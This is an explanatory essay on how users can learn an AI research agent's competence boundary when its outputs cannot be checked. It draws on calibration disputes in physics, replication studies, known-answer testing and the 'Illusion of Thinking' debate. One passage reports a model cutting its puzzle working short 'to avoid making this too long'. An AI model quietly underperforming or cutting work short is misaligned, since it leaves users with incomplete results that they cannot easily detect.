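# How users learn where an AI agent's competence ends when its outputs cannot be independently checked

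## What it means to rely on results you cannot check

An AI research agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, a database or a programming environment. It works in a loop, taking a step, receiving the result and choosing the next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems that carry out at least one stage of research and choose their own next action within it, which excludes a chatbot that a person steers prompt by prompt. Some agents handle a single stage, such as a literature search, while others go all the way from question to manuscript. According to *HLER* (2026), the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich picks economics questions, retrieves public datasets, writes the statistical code and drafts the paper, which language models then referee.

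People who give an agent this kind of work usually want an answer they do not already have. To use the agent well, they need to know its competence boundary, the division between the tasks it does reliably and the tasks it does not. They could find that boundary directly by collecting outputs and seeing which are right, but this requires an independent check, which is a way to tell whether an output is right without relying on the agent that produced it. Often no such check exists, so users must judge the agent indirectly. They can give it known-answer tests (tasks whose correct result the tester already has), compare several sources, inspect how the agent worked, or draw on their own and other people's experience.

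### An irregular boundary

Reliability here means r(x), the probability that an agent gets a task of kind x right. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time overall may have an r of 0.99 for one kind of task and 0.4 for another, since the 80 percent is the mean of r over whatever mix of tasks was tested. Any single output is either right or wrong, so r(x) describes the share the agent would get right over many tasks that are alike in the respects a user can see. Users can group tasks in more than one way. For example, the same analysis can be grouped with others that have small samples or with others that use survey data, and the agent may have a different success rate in each group.

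A single model's scores can vary a good deal from task to task. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 98 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 65 percent on tasks from real scientific workflows, such as analysing data and running simulations. Performance can also differ between tasks that look alike. In the experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants, who did much better with a language model on tasks within its reach but worse on a task of similar difficulty outside it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that superficially rephrasing the instructions changes some models' performance much more than others'. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone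 inserts irrelevant information. Developers have since replaced the models tested in these last two findings, so the size of the effects may have changed.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes mathematically how such a boundary could arise. Tasks lie along a line. The AI model has the correct answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, while the true answers drift randomly. The expected squared error is ab/(a + b) for a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other. This error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

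Wide gaps in a model's knowledge matter more than their number suggests. Gans compares them to the spans of a bridge. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80 percent of the walk on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A benchmark that counts every gap once therefore makes the model look more reliable than it is in use. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long ones still take up 80 percent of the walk. In the same way, a better model makes smaller errors that are just as uneven. This assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If a model's knowledge is densest where most people ask questions, an ordinary user will meet the wide gaps less often than this calculation implies. A researcher working on unanswered questions will probably meet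 them more often.

The users in this model cannot see where the supports are. If they could, they would use the AI only across short spans, and they would benefit even from an AI too unreliable to use blindly.

### Four reasons a check may be missing

People often cannot check results because checking costs too much. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check grows. Gusev and Bernal Neira encountered this gap when they left agents working for a few weeks on optimization theory and physical science, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. The agents produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes. At three working days per item, which Gusev and Bernal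 Neira suspect is too little, a full review would take one person about 160 working days.

A new result poses a different problem because there is no reference answer to compare it with. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains that a program that identifies leap years is easy to test because people already know the right answers, but that for most real programs they don't. Scientific software is hard to test because researchers often write it to find answers nobody has yet, as *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) points out. Testers then use partial checks, such as checking that every year the program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. That check would not catch a program that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year, since 1900 is divisible by 4.

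In other cases a check exists, but the user lacks the expertise to carry it out. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a result that Anthropic reported in August 2026. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66 percent of them do, up from about 42 percent in the best earlier result. The employee could not tell whether the proof was valid, but mathematicians could read it, and a proof-checking program could verify each step.

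Sometimes users have no other way to learn the fact. Ding and colleagues discuss agents that predict the outcomes of clinical trials nobody has run, so there is no result yet to check the prediction against. Claims about what a policy caused are even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same country in the same years without the policy.

These obstacles can occur together, and they call for different remedies. Users can pay for more checking, ask a colleague with the right training to check for them, or wait for a trial to end. But nobody can observe how a country would have fared without a policy it adopted, however much they spend.

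### From proofs to interpretations

Research outputs also differ in how strongly they can be checked. Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass with a false claim. If we apply the same criteria to common kinds of research output, the order is roughly as follows, from most to least checkable.

| Kind of output | Strongest check usually available | What a pass leaves open |
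|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program that verifies every logical step | Whether the formal statement is the one intended |
| Tested code | Running it on inputs with known results | Its behaviour on inputs nobody tried |
| Reproducible data analysis | Rerunning the code on the same data | Whether the data and method suit the question |
| Literature synthesis | Reading the cited sources | Whether sources are missing, and whether the conclusion follows |
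| Interpretation of an open question | The judgement of experts or of other models | Whether the interpretation is true |

Rerunning a data analysis can show that it is repeatable, but it cannot resolve disagreements that come from the choice of method. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same trading data for one exchange-traded fund and the same six hypotheses. On trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the agents' estimates. On market efficiency, two ways of computing one statistic gave median estimates of opposite sign, +1.6 and −0.6 percent a year. Where several methods are defensible, there may be no single right answer for a check to find.

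Many systems come without the information needed to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent had random seeds or execution records.

A single output can also contain claims from several rows of the table. For example, an agent may claim that an equation predicts new measurements, which anyone can test, and that it is the true physical law, which a good fit does not establish. Ding and colleagues therefore assess trust separately for each claim, and warn that people tend to extend their trust in the best-checked claim to the rest. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in materials science, where a published correction to a celebrated autonomous-discovery result clarified that the "novel" compounds were new to the prediction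 platform, but not necessarily to science.

### Two hundred analyses

Suppose an economist has an agent run 200 analyses, each reporting whether a policy raised or lowered an outcome. One might report whether a higher minimum wage lowered employment, and another whether free school meals raised attendance. Suppose also that every question has one right answer, an assumption the trading data don't support. Unknown to the economist, 40 of the reports are wrong.

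The scale is realistic. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers under 62,409 specifications. Scripts and other agents checked each step, but Gao and Xiao acknowledge that some of the agents' mistakes may have passed both kinds of check.

The economist can accept a report or reject it, and rejecting means discarding it or redoing the work. That gives four possible outcomes.

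| | The economist accepts | The economist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The report is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **The report is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Users over-rely on an agent when they accept a wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject or redo a correct one. To avoid both, they need what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

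A general level of trust does not supply that ability. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Two people can have the same number and follow entirely different recommendations. (The economist, who has no answer of their own to most of the 200 questions, would not even get a number.)

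Suppose the economist has somehow learned that the agent is right 80 percent of the time. Accepting all 200 reports produces 160 correct decisions and 40 cases of over-reliance. Accepting a random 80 percent of the reports matches trust to the agent's record, but produces only 136 correct decisions on average, from accepting 128 right reports and rejecting 8 wrong ones. The economist also accepts 32 wrong reports and rejects 32 right ones. Someone who accepted only the 160 right reports would also have accepted 80 percent of them, but would have made no mistakes.

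Even partial knowledge of the boundary helps the economist. If 30 of the 40 errors were among 50 analyses with small samples, the economist could set those 50 aside, accept the other 150, and make 170 correct decisions. The agent's own statements of certainty may not help. Confidence calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. An agent that attached "80 percent sure" to all 200 reports would have perfect confidence calibration, but the economist still couldn't tell which 40 to doubt.

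People can make more accurate decisions by trusting an AI system more, without getting better at judging when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right in 75 percent of cases. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. People with the fullest display followed 77.4 percent of correct advice and overrode 35.4 percent of wrong advice, compared with 67.8 and 43.8 percent for those with the barest. They agreed with the system more often whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher only because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the system had usually been wrong, the same shift would have lowered their accuracy.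 Even with the fullest display, people were right about 67 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting every piece of advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two standards for judging whether a person relied on an agent appropriately. Under outcome grading, accepting a report was appropriate if the report turns out to be right. Under strategy grading, deferring is appropriate if the agent's expected performance on the task is better than the person's own. The economist cannot see outcomes and so can only aim for a good strategy, which requires estimating r(x) for each analysis.

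Evidence for that estimate is easy to misread. If the economist rechecks only the surprising reports, they get selective feedback, meaning that they learn the truth only about outputs they had a reason to examine, and they miss plausible mistakes. Running a second agent may help, but if the two agents have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to fail on the same cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

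### The precedent of scientific instruments

Scientists have been in the economist's position before. The first people to point telescopes at the sky, and much later the builders of gravitational-wave detectors, had no other way to observe much of what they were looking for, so they had to establish indirectly that their instruments worked. One method is instrument calibration, which means testing a device on inputs whose correct reading the tester already knows, then correcting or bounding its errors. The known input is a surrogate signal, a stand-in for what the instrument is meant to detect, and a device that measures the surrogate well may still measure the real thing badly. Using an instrument also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Calibration does not always settle a dispute, either. The sociologist Harry Collins described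 an experimenters' regress, a circle in which a good instrument is one that gives the right result, and the right result is what a good instrument gives.

An agent differs from an instrument such as a thermometer mainly in that it is general-purpose, answers in language and seldom stays the same for long. A thermometer has one scale to calibrate, whereas an agent's good record on proofs is weak evidence about its regressions. An agent's wrong answers can also sound as confident as its right ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fluent, confident presentation as a reason why users trust incorrect outputs. Users may also soon have to relearn what they learned about one model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced some of the results that Gusev and Bernal Neira collected, became public on 9 July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed eight weeks later, on 3 September.

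## When a failed replication does not show who is wrong

Collins developed the idea of the experimenters' regress from a dispute about gravitational waves, which he began studying in 1972 while it was still going on. Nobody could check the detectors independently, so physicists could only compare them, test them on substitute signals and look for mistakes in each other's work.

### Weber's detector

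General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which are so weak that they are very hard to detect. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar. As Feiten explains in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a passing wave should make the bar vibrate, and crystals would turn the vibrations into an electrical signal. He used a vacuum, a wire suspension and a stack of lead and rubber disks to keep out other disturbances.

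Some noise always remained, so the signal contained random peaks. Weber therefore ran two bars in different places and counted the peaks that appeared in both at once. To estimate how many of these coincidences were accidental, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. A wave would shake both bars together, so real signals should produce extra coincidences only when the delay was zero. In 1969 Weber claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day. They also seemed to follow the Earth's rotation relative to the stars, as if the source lay in a fixed direction in space. James Levine, who later worked on one of the replications, recalled that this pattern did the most to persuade him and others to attempt them (Franklin and Collins, 2016, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*).

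Physicists had a theoretical reason to doubt Weber's result, since the rate he reported was about 1,000 times what general relativity implied. Six other groups looked for gravitational waves and found none.

### The circle

A null result could mean that there were no detectable waves or that the new detector was poor. To find out which, the physicists needed a good detector, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether there were waves for it to find.

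People usually escape this circle because they agree on what success looks like. Nobody doubts that a laser works once it has vaporised concrete. Inspecting the apparatus is a poor substitute for seeing it work, because running an experiment takes tacit knowledge. Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done an experiment properly is to look at the result.

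Both sides could point to many faults because the detectors differed in the material of the bar, the way they sensed vibration, the electronics, the frequency they responded to and the statistics used to separate signal from noise. Weber criticised all six replications, and his own critics found fault with five of them. If a critic's bar responded to a different frequency and found nothing, a supporter could even take the null result as a sign that the waves might exist only at Weber's frequency. Supporters could answer the theoretical objection in a similar way, for example by suggesting that the source was closer to the Earth than anyone had assumed.

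When Collins asked physicists how they judged one another's experiments, they mentioned personality, the prestige of a university, whether someone worked in industry, and nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. The interviews alone don't show this because, as Feiten points out, scientists may use social criteria even when scientific ones are available.

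### Calibrating with a substitute

Calibration seems able to settle such a dispute because it tests a detector without using the disputed signal. Some of Weber's critics applied electrostatic pulses (short pushes from an electric force) to their detector bars and checked whether the detectors registered them. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same, and the results suggested that the critics' detectors were at least as sensitive as his.

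The pulse was a surrogate signal, so the test assumed that a bar responds to a pulse as it would to a gravitational wave. This kind of assumption is harmless for most instruments. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (Boyd, 2021) quotes Collins on the voltmeter, where the known voltage used for calibration acts on the meter just as an unknown one will. But an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of a bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One researcher made this objection and tried instead to calibrate a detector with the gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. Collins notes in *Changing Order* (1985) that Weber could still have answered that the pull of a nearby moving mass is not a gravitational wave.

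A surrogate signal begs the question when people disagree about the properties it is supposed to share with the real one. The critics extracted signals with a linear algorithm, which was better at finding short pulses. Weber preferred a nonlinear one, which gave him more coincidences. He admitted that the linear algorithm did better on short pulses, and concluded that gravitational waves must be longer than his critics expected. On this reasoning, Weber's poor score on the test pulses was evidence about the waves. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claims for longer if he had rejected electrostatic calibration.

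### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002) that the scientific community rejected Weber's claims for good reasons. The critics' detectors picked up the calibration pulses, but Weber's did not, and neither did the critics' when they used his analysis procedure. To check whether their algorithm was hiding the waves, the critics ran Weber's nonlinear algorithm on their own data and searched separately for longer pulses, and still found nothing. They had also exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results.

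Franklin also lists mistakes in Weber's analysis. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose records were later found to be from times four hours apart, so no wave could have caused them. This was an accidental known-answer test, in which Weber found an excess when the right answer was none. It is stronger evidence than the calibration pulses because it doesn't depend on what gravitational waves are like.

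Some physicists suspected that Weber had adjusted his analysis until a signal appeared. One critic described him trying a dozen definitions of a signal and twenty thresholds on the same data. If each of those 240 combinations independently had a 0.27 percent chance of producing a "three-standard-deviation" effect from noise, the chance of getting at least one would be about 48 percent. However, the story is second-hand, and Franklin and Collins present it as a widely held view rather than an eyewitness account.

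The critics also tested one of Weber's physical explanations, that a bar might store energy and release it when a wave arrived, making it more sensitive than theory implied. In *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, published by Nautilus, Franklin describes how Ronald Drever's group spent two months injecting pulses too small to detect, and none became detectable. The group then sent in trains of five equal, larger pulses. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have gained the most, but all five came out about the same height.

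Weber kept defending his work. In 1976 he reported that his excess persisted across a range of thresholds, and in 1977 he wrote that he had withdrawn from processing the data five years earlier. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer these defences. In 1978, though, Kafka and Schnupp published a null result from an experiment they had made as similar to Weber's as possible. They used both a linear algorithm and a close approximation to Weber's algorithm.

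Franklin calls the physicists' decision a reasoned judgement. He does not claim that they followed a formal rule, and there is no rule for how many errors discredit an experiment.

### What each side establishes

Collins answers that the evidence did not force anyone to reject Weber, and that he never said the critics were irrational or replication was impossible. Several physicists with null results were cautious about them, since their own lack of skill might have been to blame. Collins recounts in *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981) that this changed after Richard Garwin published an unambiguous rejection and others began to speak as plainly. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves would have "sunk without trace".

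Both accounts can be true. Franklin shows that the critics had reasons that did not assume the waves were absent, most importantly the four-hour error. Collins shows that no single null result was decisive, and that someone had to judge how much all the faults mattered together. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes the middle position that a scientist's credibility can be evidence. A physicist who distrusted Weber's later papers because of his earlier errors was relying on his record as well as his reputation. By 2016 Franklin and Collins were writing together and agreed that acceptance has a social component, but they still disagreed about method and about what the people involved had intended.

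Slobodan Perović challenged a different part of Franklin's argument, that calibration is independent of the experiment's outcome. Boyd describes Perović's example from the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists there use the known mass of a particle called the top quark to calibrate their detectors, then use the detectors to measure that mass more precisely. They avoid circularity by calibrating with the best earlier value rather than the one they are measuring, so each round improves on the one before. Perović concludes that calibration and measurement can depend on each other without leaving the decision to social factors, because the physicists still have technical reasons for each step.

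Boyd replies that the first round relied entirely on data from the Tevatron, an older American accelerator. Without that independent starting point, the later rounds could not have begun. She also distinguishes the circle from a true regress. A surrogate signal breaks the circle but leaves the regress, because someone must have measured the surrogate with another instrument, which also needed calibrating. In practice, scientists stop at assumptions they accept provisionally and revise if later results go wrong.

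Physicists resolved this circle differently for gravitational waves, by agreeing that they had detected one in September 2015. That agreement followed decades of work, including rehearsals on secretly inserted signals. Collins observes that they can now judge a detector by its results, as people already do with lasers.

### The mark of a good pump

Three centuries before Weber, two experimenters disagreed about whether the same effect showed that a pump was working or broken. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer made the case famous in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, which Boyd examines in detail.

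In the experiment, a tube of liquid stands upside down in a dish of the same liquid. Robert Boyle believed that air pressing on the liquid in the dish holds the column up. When he put a four-foot column of water inside a glass vessel and pumped out the air, the water fell, as he expected. In Holland, Christiaan Huygens built his own pump and repeated the experiment, but first removed the dissolved air from the water. His column stayed up however long he pumped.

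By February 1662 Huygens was treating this "anomalous suspension" as the mark of a good pump. Boyle suspected that Huygens's pump had left air in the vessel, and suggested that he check with a gauge. Boyle could not try the experiment himself because both pumps in England were out of action. In mid-1663 Huygens travelled to London, and within about a week Robert Hooke had produced the effect there. Boyle saw the suspension himself but still wanted a gauge. Shapin and Schaffer take the London result as evidence that replication depended on judgement and on people witnessing the experiment together.

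Nauenberg (2015), in *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*, repeated Boyle's and Huygens's versions of the experiment with a modern pump. He concluded that the seventeenth-century pumps must have left more than 15% of atmospheric pressure in the vessel, enough to hold up four feet of water. The water in Boyle's version fell because dissolved air bubbled out, collected at the top of the tube and pushed the column down. Boyle had therefore got the result he expected partly for the wrong reason, and Huygens had chosen a test of the pump that a better pump would have failed. A gauge would have measured the vacuum without relying on the disputed effect.

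### Expert-revised replications

Psychology researchers often blame a failed replication on the replicators' poor protocol. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this explanation in Many Labs 5 (2020), using ten findings from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, an earlier large replication effort. The original authors had raised concerns about all ten replication designs before anyone collected data, and only one replication had produced a statistically significant effect.

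Ebersole and colleagues revised the protocols and had experts review them in advance. Several laboratories then ran both the old and revised protocols, with a median of 6.5 laboratories and about 1,280 participants per finding. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Version of the study | Median effect size (r) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
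| First replications | 0.11 |
| New replications, old protocol | 0.04 |
| New replications, revised protocol | 0.05 |

Expert revision of the protocols made almost no difference, with an estimated improvement of 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. If poor protocols had caused the failures, the revised ones should have moved the results back towards 0.37. Ten findings are too few to show that protocols never matter, and an effect might still depend on some condition that no expert thought to restore. But the original authors' side had a fair chance to fix the protocols, and the effects still did not return.

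### The agent or the user

When an AI agent fails at a task, the user can blame the agent or the way they set it up. Pierre Duhem, a physicist and philosopher whom Boyd quotes, argued that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis, only a group of them. A failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. A user who gives an agent a task likewise assumes that the model can do it, the prompt is clear, the tools work, the settings allow enough time and output, and whoever grades the result is right about what counts as success.

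A user who misjudges why the agent failed will choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the economist from the previous section gives the agent a survey without explaining that the value 99 means "no answer", so the agent treats 99 as a real measurement and produces nonsense. If the economist concludes that the agent can't analyse surveys, they will under-rely on it for many tasks it could do well. Another economist might always blame the prompt and keep rewording it until the estimate looks plausible. This repeats Huygens's mistake of judging a set-up by whether it gives the expected result, and it can lead to over-reliance on a wrong answer.

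### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers argued publicly over this question, using puzzles whose solutions a program could check. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

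Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. Near the size at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

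Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. It pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actor-protector pairs must cross a river, and no actor may be near another's protector unless their own is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger versions, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues answered that models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

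Lawsen's other main objection was that models ran out of tokens to write the moves. The first version of the comment assumed that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models collapsed. Readers pointed out that models do not work this way. If a model writes the list once, at about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Most models failed before 9 disks, and even 9 disks need only about 5,000 tokens, so the token limit itself can't explain the collapse.

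Lawsen then suggested that models were choosing to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that this trial was small. It also tested a different skill, because the program is a common textbook exercise that a model can write even if it can't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

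Accuracy can also collapse as puzzles grow even if a model's ability at each step stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) about 73 percent of the time and an 8-disk puzzle (255 moves) about 8 percent of the time. These compounding errors explain the shape of the curve, but not why the models wrote less working as the puzzles grew.

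*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) later reran the tests. It let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller steps, which removed the pressure on output length, but they still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty, because a four-seat boat can get any number of pairs across if two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back each time. The testers were therefore responsible for the failures on impossible puzzles, but the Tower of Hanoi failures did show a weakness in the models.

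These results describe models from 2025. An agent that can run code should have no trouble with the Tower of Hanoi today, since the models Lawsen tested could already write a program to solve it. Current models' mathematics results also suggest that they reason much better. But we can't infer from this how many moves a 2026 model can write out without running code before it makes a mistake, and users have little reason to make a model solve the puzzle that way.

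### Separating the explanations

Both sides of a dispute over a failed replication can agree beforehand which changes to the set-up they will try and what each result would mean.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Reword it several ways without adding information | The agent succeeds with most of the new wordings |
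| Missing tool | Let the agent run code or search | It succeeds only with the tool |
| Limit on output | Raise the limit, or ask for a shorter form of the answer | Failures disappear when the answer fits |
| Faulty task or grading | Submit a solution already known to be right | The grader rejects it, or no solution exists |
| Limit of the model | Make all the changes above | The agent still fails |

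They need to agree in advance because a user who tries enough set-ups will eventually find one that works by luck. An agent with a 5 percent chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has about a 64 percent chance of getting it at least once in 20 attempts. Users should also fix the number of attempts and the grading rule, and repeat any successful set-up on new tasks of the same kind. In Many Labs 5, experts likewise proposed their improvements before they could see the results.

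A list of set-up changes drawn up by beginners may omit the one that matters, so someone skilled with the agent should also attempt the task. If the skilled user succeeds, the first user's set-up was probably at fault, unless the skilled user solved the hard part in the prompt. For example, if they broke a puzzle into steps for the agent, the success is partly theirs. A skilled user's failure is weaker evidence about what the agent can do, because a better set-up may still exist. That evidence gets stronger as more skilled users try different approaches and fail.

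For practical purposes, the limits of an agent's competence depend on both the agent and its set-up. A beginner who can't reproduce an expert's set-up should plan around their own results, even if the model can do more.

Suppose the economist and a skilled colleague use the same agent on a question whose answer nobody knows, and get different estimates. They have learned that the set-up matters, but not which estimate is right. To find out whose set-up is better, they have to compare the two on tasks with known answers, then decide whether those tasks are similar enough to the open question.

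## Testing with cases whose answer is known

The economist wants to know how often the agent gets policy analyses wrong. They can estimate this from its mistakes on known-answer tests.

Users first need to collect cases that resemble the real work. If the agent will produce results, each case is a question with its known answer. If it will check results, the collection needs both sound and faulty cases, because a checker that objected to everything would catch every error. Users then run the agent with the instructions and tools it will have in real use. For a checker, they count the misses (faulty cases it passes) and the false alarms (sound cases it objects to).

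False alarms can use up much of the time a checker was meant to save. Suppose a checker misses 5 percent of faulty reports and objects to 20 percent of sound ones. It would flag 38 of the economist's 40 wrong reports, but also 32 of the 160 right ones, so nearly half of its objections would be false alarms. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of doing economic theory with AI, treats each objection from a checking model as a lead for a person to follow up. It presents misses as the greater concern, because a flaw may remain even when the checker's attempts find none.

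### What a clean score proves

If an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it will pass all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of an agent that passed every test. For small p the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

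If the agent gets all 30 of the economist's known cases right, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/30, or 10 percent. With one failure, the bound would be about 15 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 tests without a failure.

But 20 percent of the real reports are wrong. An agent that failed 20 percent of the known cases would get 30 in a row right only about 0.1 percent of the time (0.8³⁰). The economist could have been that lucky, but it is far more likely that the known cases were easier than the real work. The rule of three bounds the error rate only for cases like those in the test.

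The economist may have taken the known cases from famous studies with large samples. In the earlier example, the agent made errors in 30 of the 50 analyses with small samples but in only 10 of the other 150, or about 7 percent. An agent with a 7 percent error rate would get all 30 known cases right about 13 percent of the time, so a perfect score would not be very surprising. Five known cases with small samples would probably have exposed the problem, because an agent that is wrong on 60 percent of such analyses has only a 1 percent chance of getting all five right.

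If an agent passes every test, the economist still doesn't know where its competence ends. The economist can find out by making the cases harder in one respect at a time, for example by shrinking the sample, until the agent starts to make mistakes.

### From ships to Jupiter's moons

Galileo's first telescopes passed known-answer tests on Earth. In August 1609 he took Venetian senators up the bell tower of St Mark's, where they saw ships through the telescope about two hours before they could see them with the naked eye. When a ship came into harbour, anyone could compare it with what the telescope had shown. The following January he saw small points of light beside Jupiter that nobody could see without a telescope, and concluded that they were four moons circling it.

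Martin Horky, an assistant to the Bologna astronomer Giovanni Antonio Magini, tried Galileo's telescope over two nights in April 1610, when Galileo visited. He wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked extremely well on Earth but showed false images of the sky, where some single stars appeared double. Galileo's own notes for those nights record two of Jupiter's moons and then four.

Horky's objection was reasonable, because ships are large, nearby and often brightly lit, while stars are points of light against a dark sky, so a lens could do well on ships and badly on stars. The doubled stars also looked like a failed known-answer test on the sky itself. But Horky's known answers came from the naked eye, which the telescope was supposed to improve on. A doubled star could be a fault in the lenses or two stars that the eye merges into one, and astronomers later found many such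 pairs.

Several kinds of evidence overcame the objection. Some came from objects that people could see both with and without the telescope. In the Pleiades, a star cluster, the telescope showed the familiar stars in their usual places, along with dozens of fainter ones. Other people also found Jupiter's moons. In late summer 1610, Kepler borrowed one of Galileo's telescopes and had each observer draw what they saw before comparing drawings. Jesuit mathematicians in Rome could not see the moons at first, but did by the end of the year with a better instrument.

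The moons also moved at regular intervals. A flaw in the glass should have produced spots around other bright objects too, and there was no reason for it to make each spot return to the same side of Jupiter at a fixed interval. By 1613 Galileo could publish forecasts of the moons' positions. The tests on ships had shown that the telescope was worth pointing at the sky, but people needed evidence from the sky to trust what they saw there.

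### LIGO's sealed envelope

Physicists cannot make a gravitational wave strong enough to detect, so they test their detectors with imitations. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States uses a laser to compare the lengths of its two four-kilometre arms, which a passing wave would change very slightly. Evans (2015), in slides for LIGO members, distinguishes three ways to imitate a wave. In a software injection, someone adds a signal to data the detector has already recorded. In a hardware injection, a device pushes on the mirror at the end of an arm, which tests the detector as well as the analysis. A blind injection does the same through a channel the analysts are not allowed to check for fake signals.

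For the observing run of 2009 and 2010, analysts at LIGO and at Virgo, a detector in Italy, agreed to a blind test. A few colleagues could secretly inject zero, one or several fake signals, and would record what they had done in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal that looked like two very dense objects spiralling together. According to LIGO's account, the scientists knew it could be fake but treated it as real. They alerted astronomers, who searched the sky for an afterglow. They also looked for faults in the detectors and calculated that chance noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. When they opened the envelope in March 2011, they learned that the signal was an injection.

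The exercise tested almost every step from the mirrors to the finished paper, including the scientists' judgement. A LIGO slide presentation (2017) notes that the secrecy worked against confirmation bias in both directions. People who hoped for a Nobel Prize had a reason to doubt the signal, and those who assumed it was fake had a reason to keep working. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, analysts recall working as hard as they ever had while wondering whether it was all a joke.

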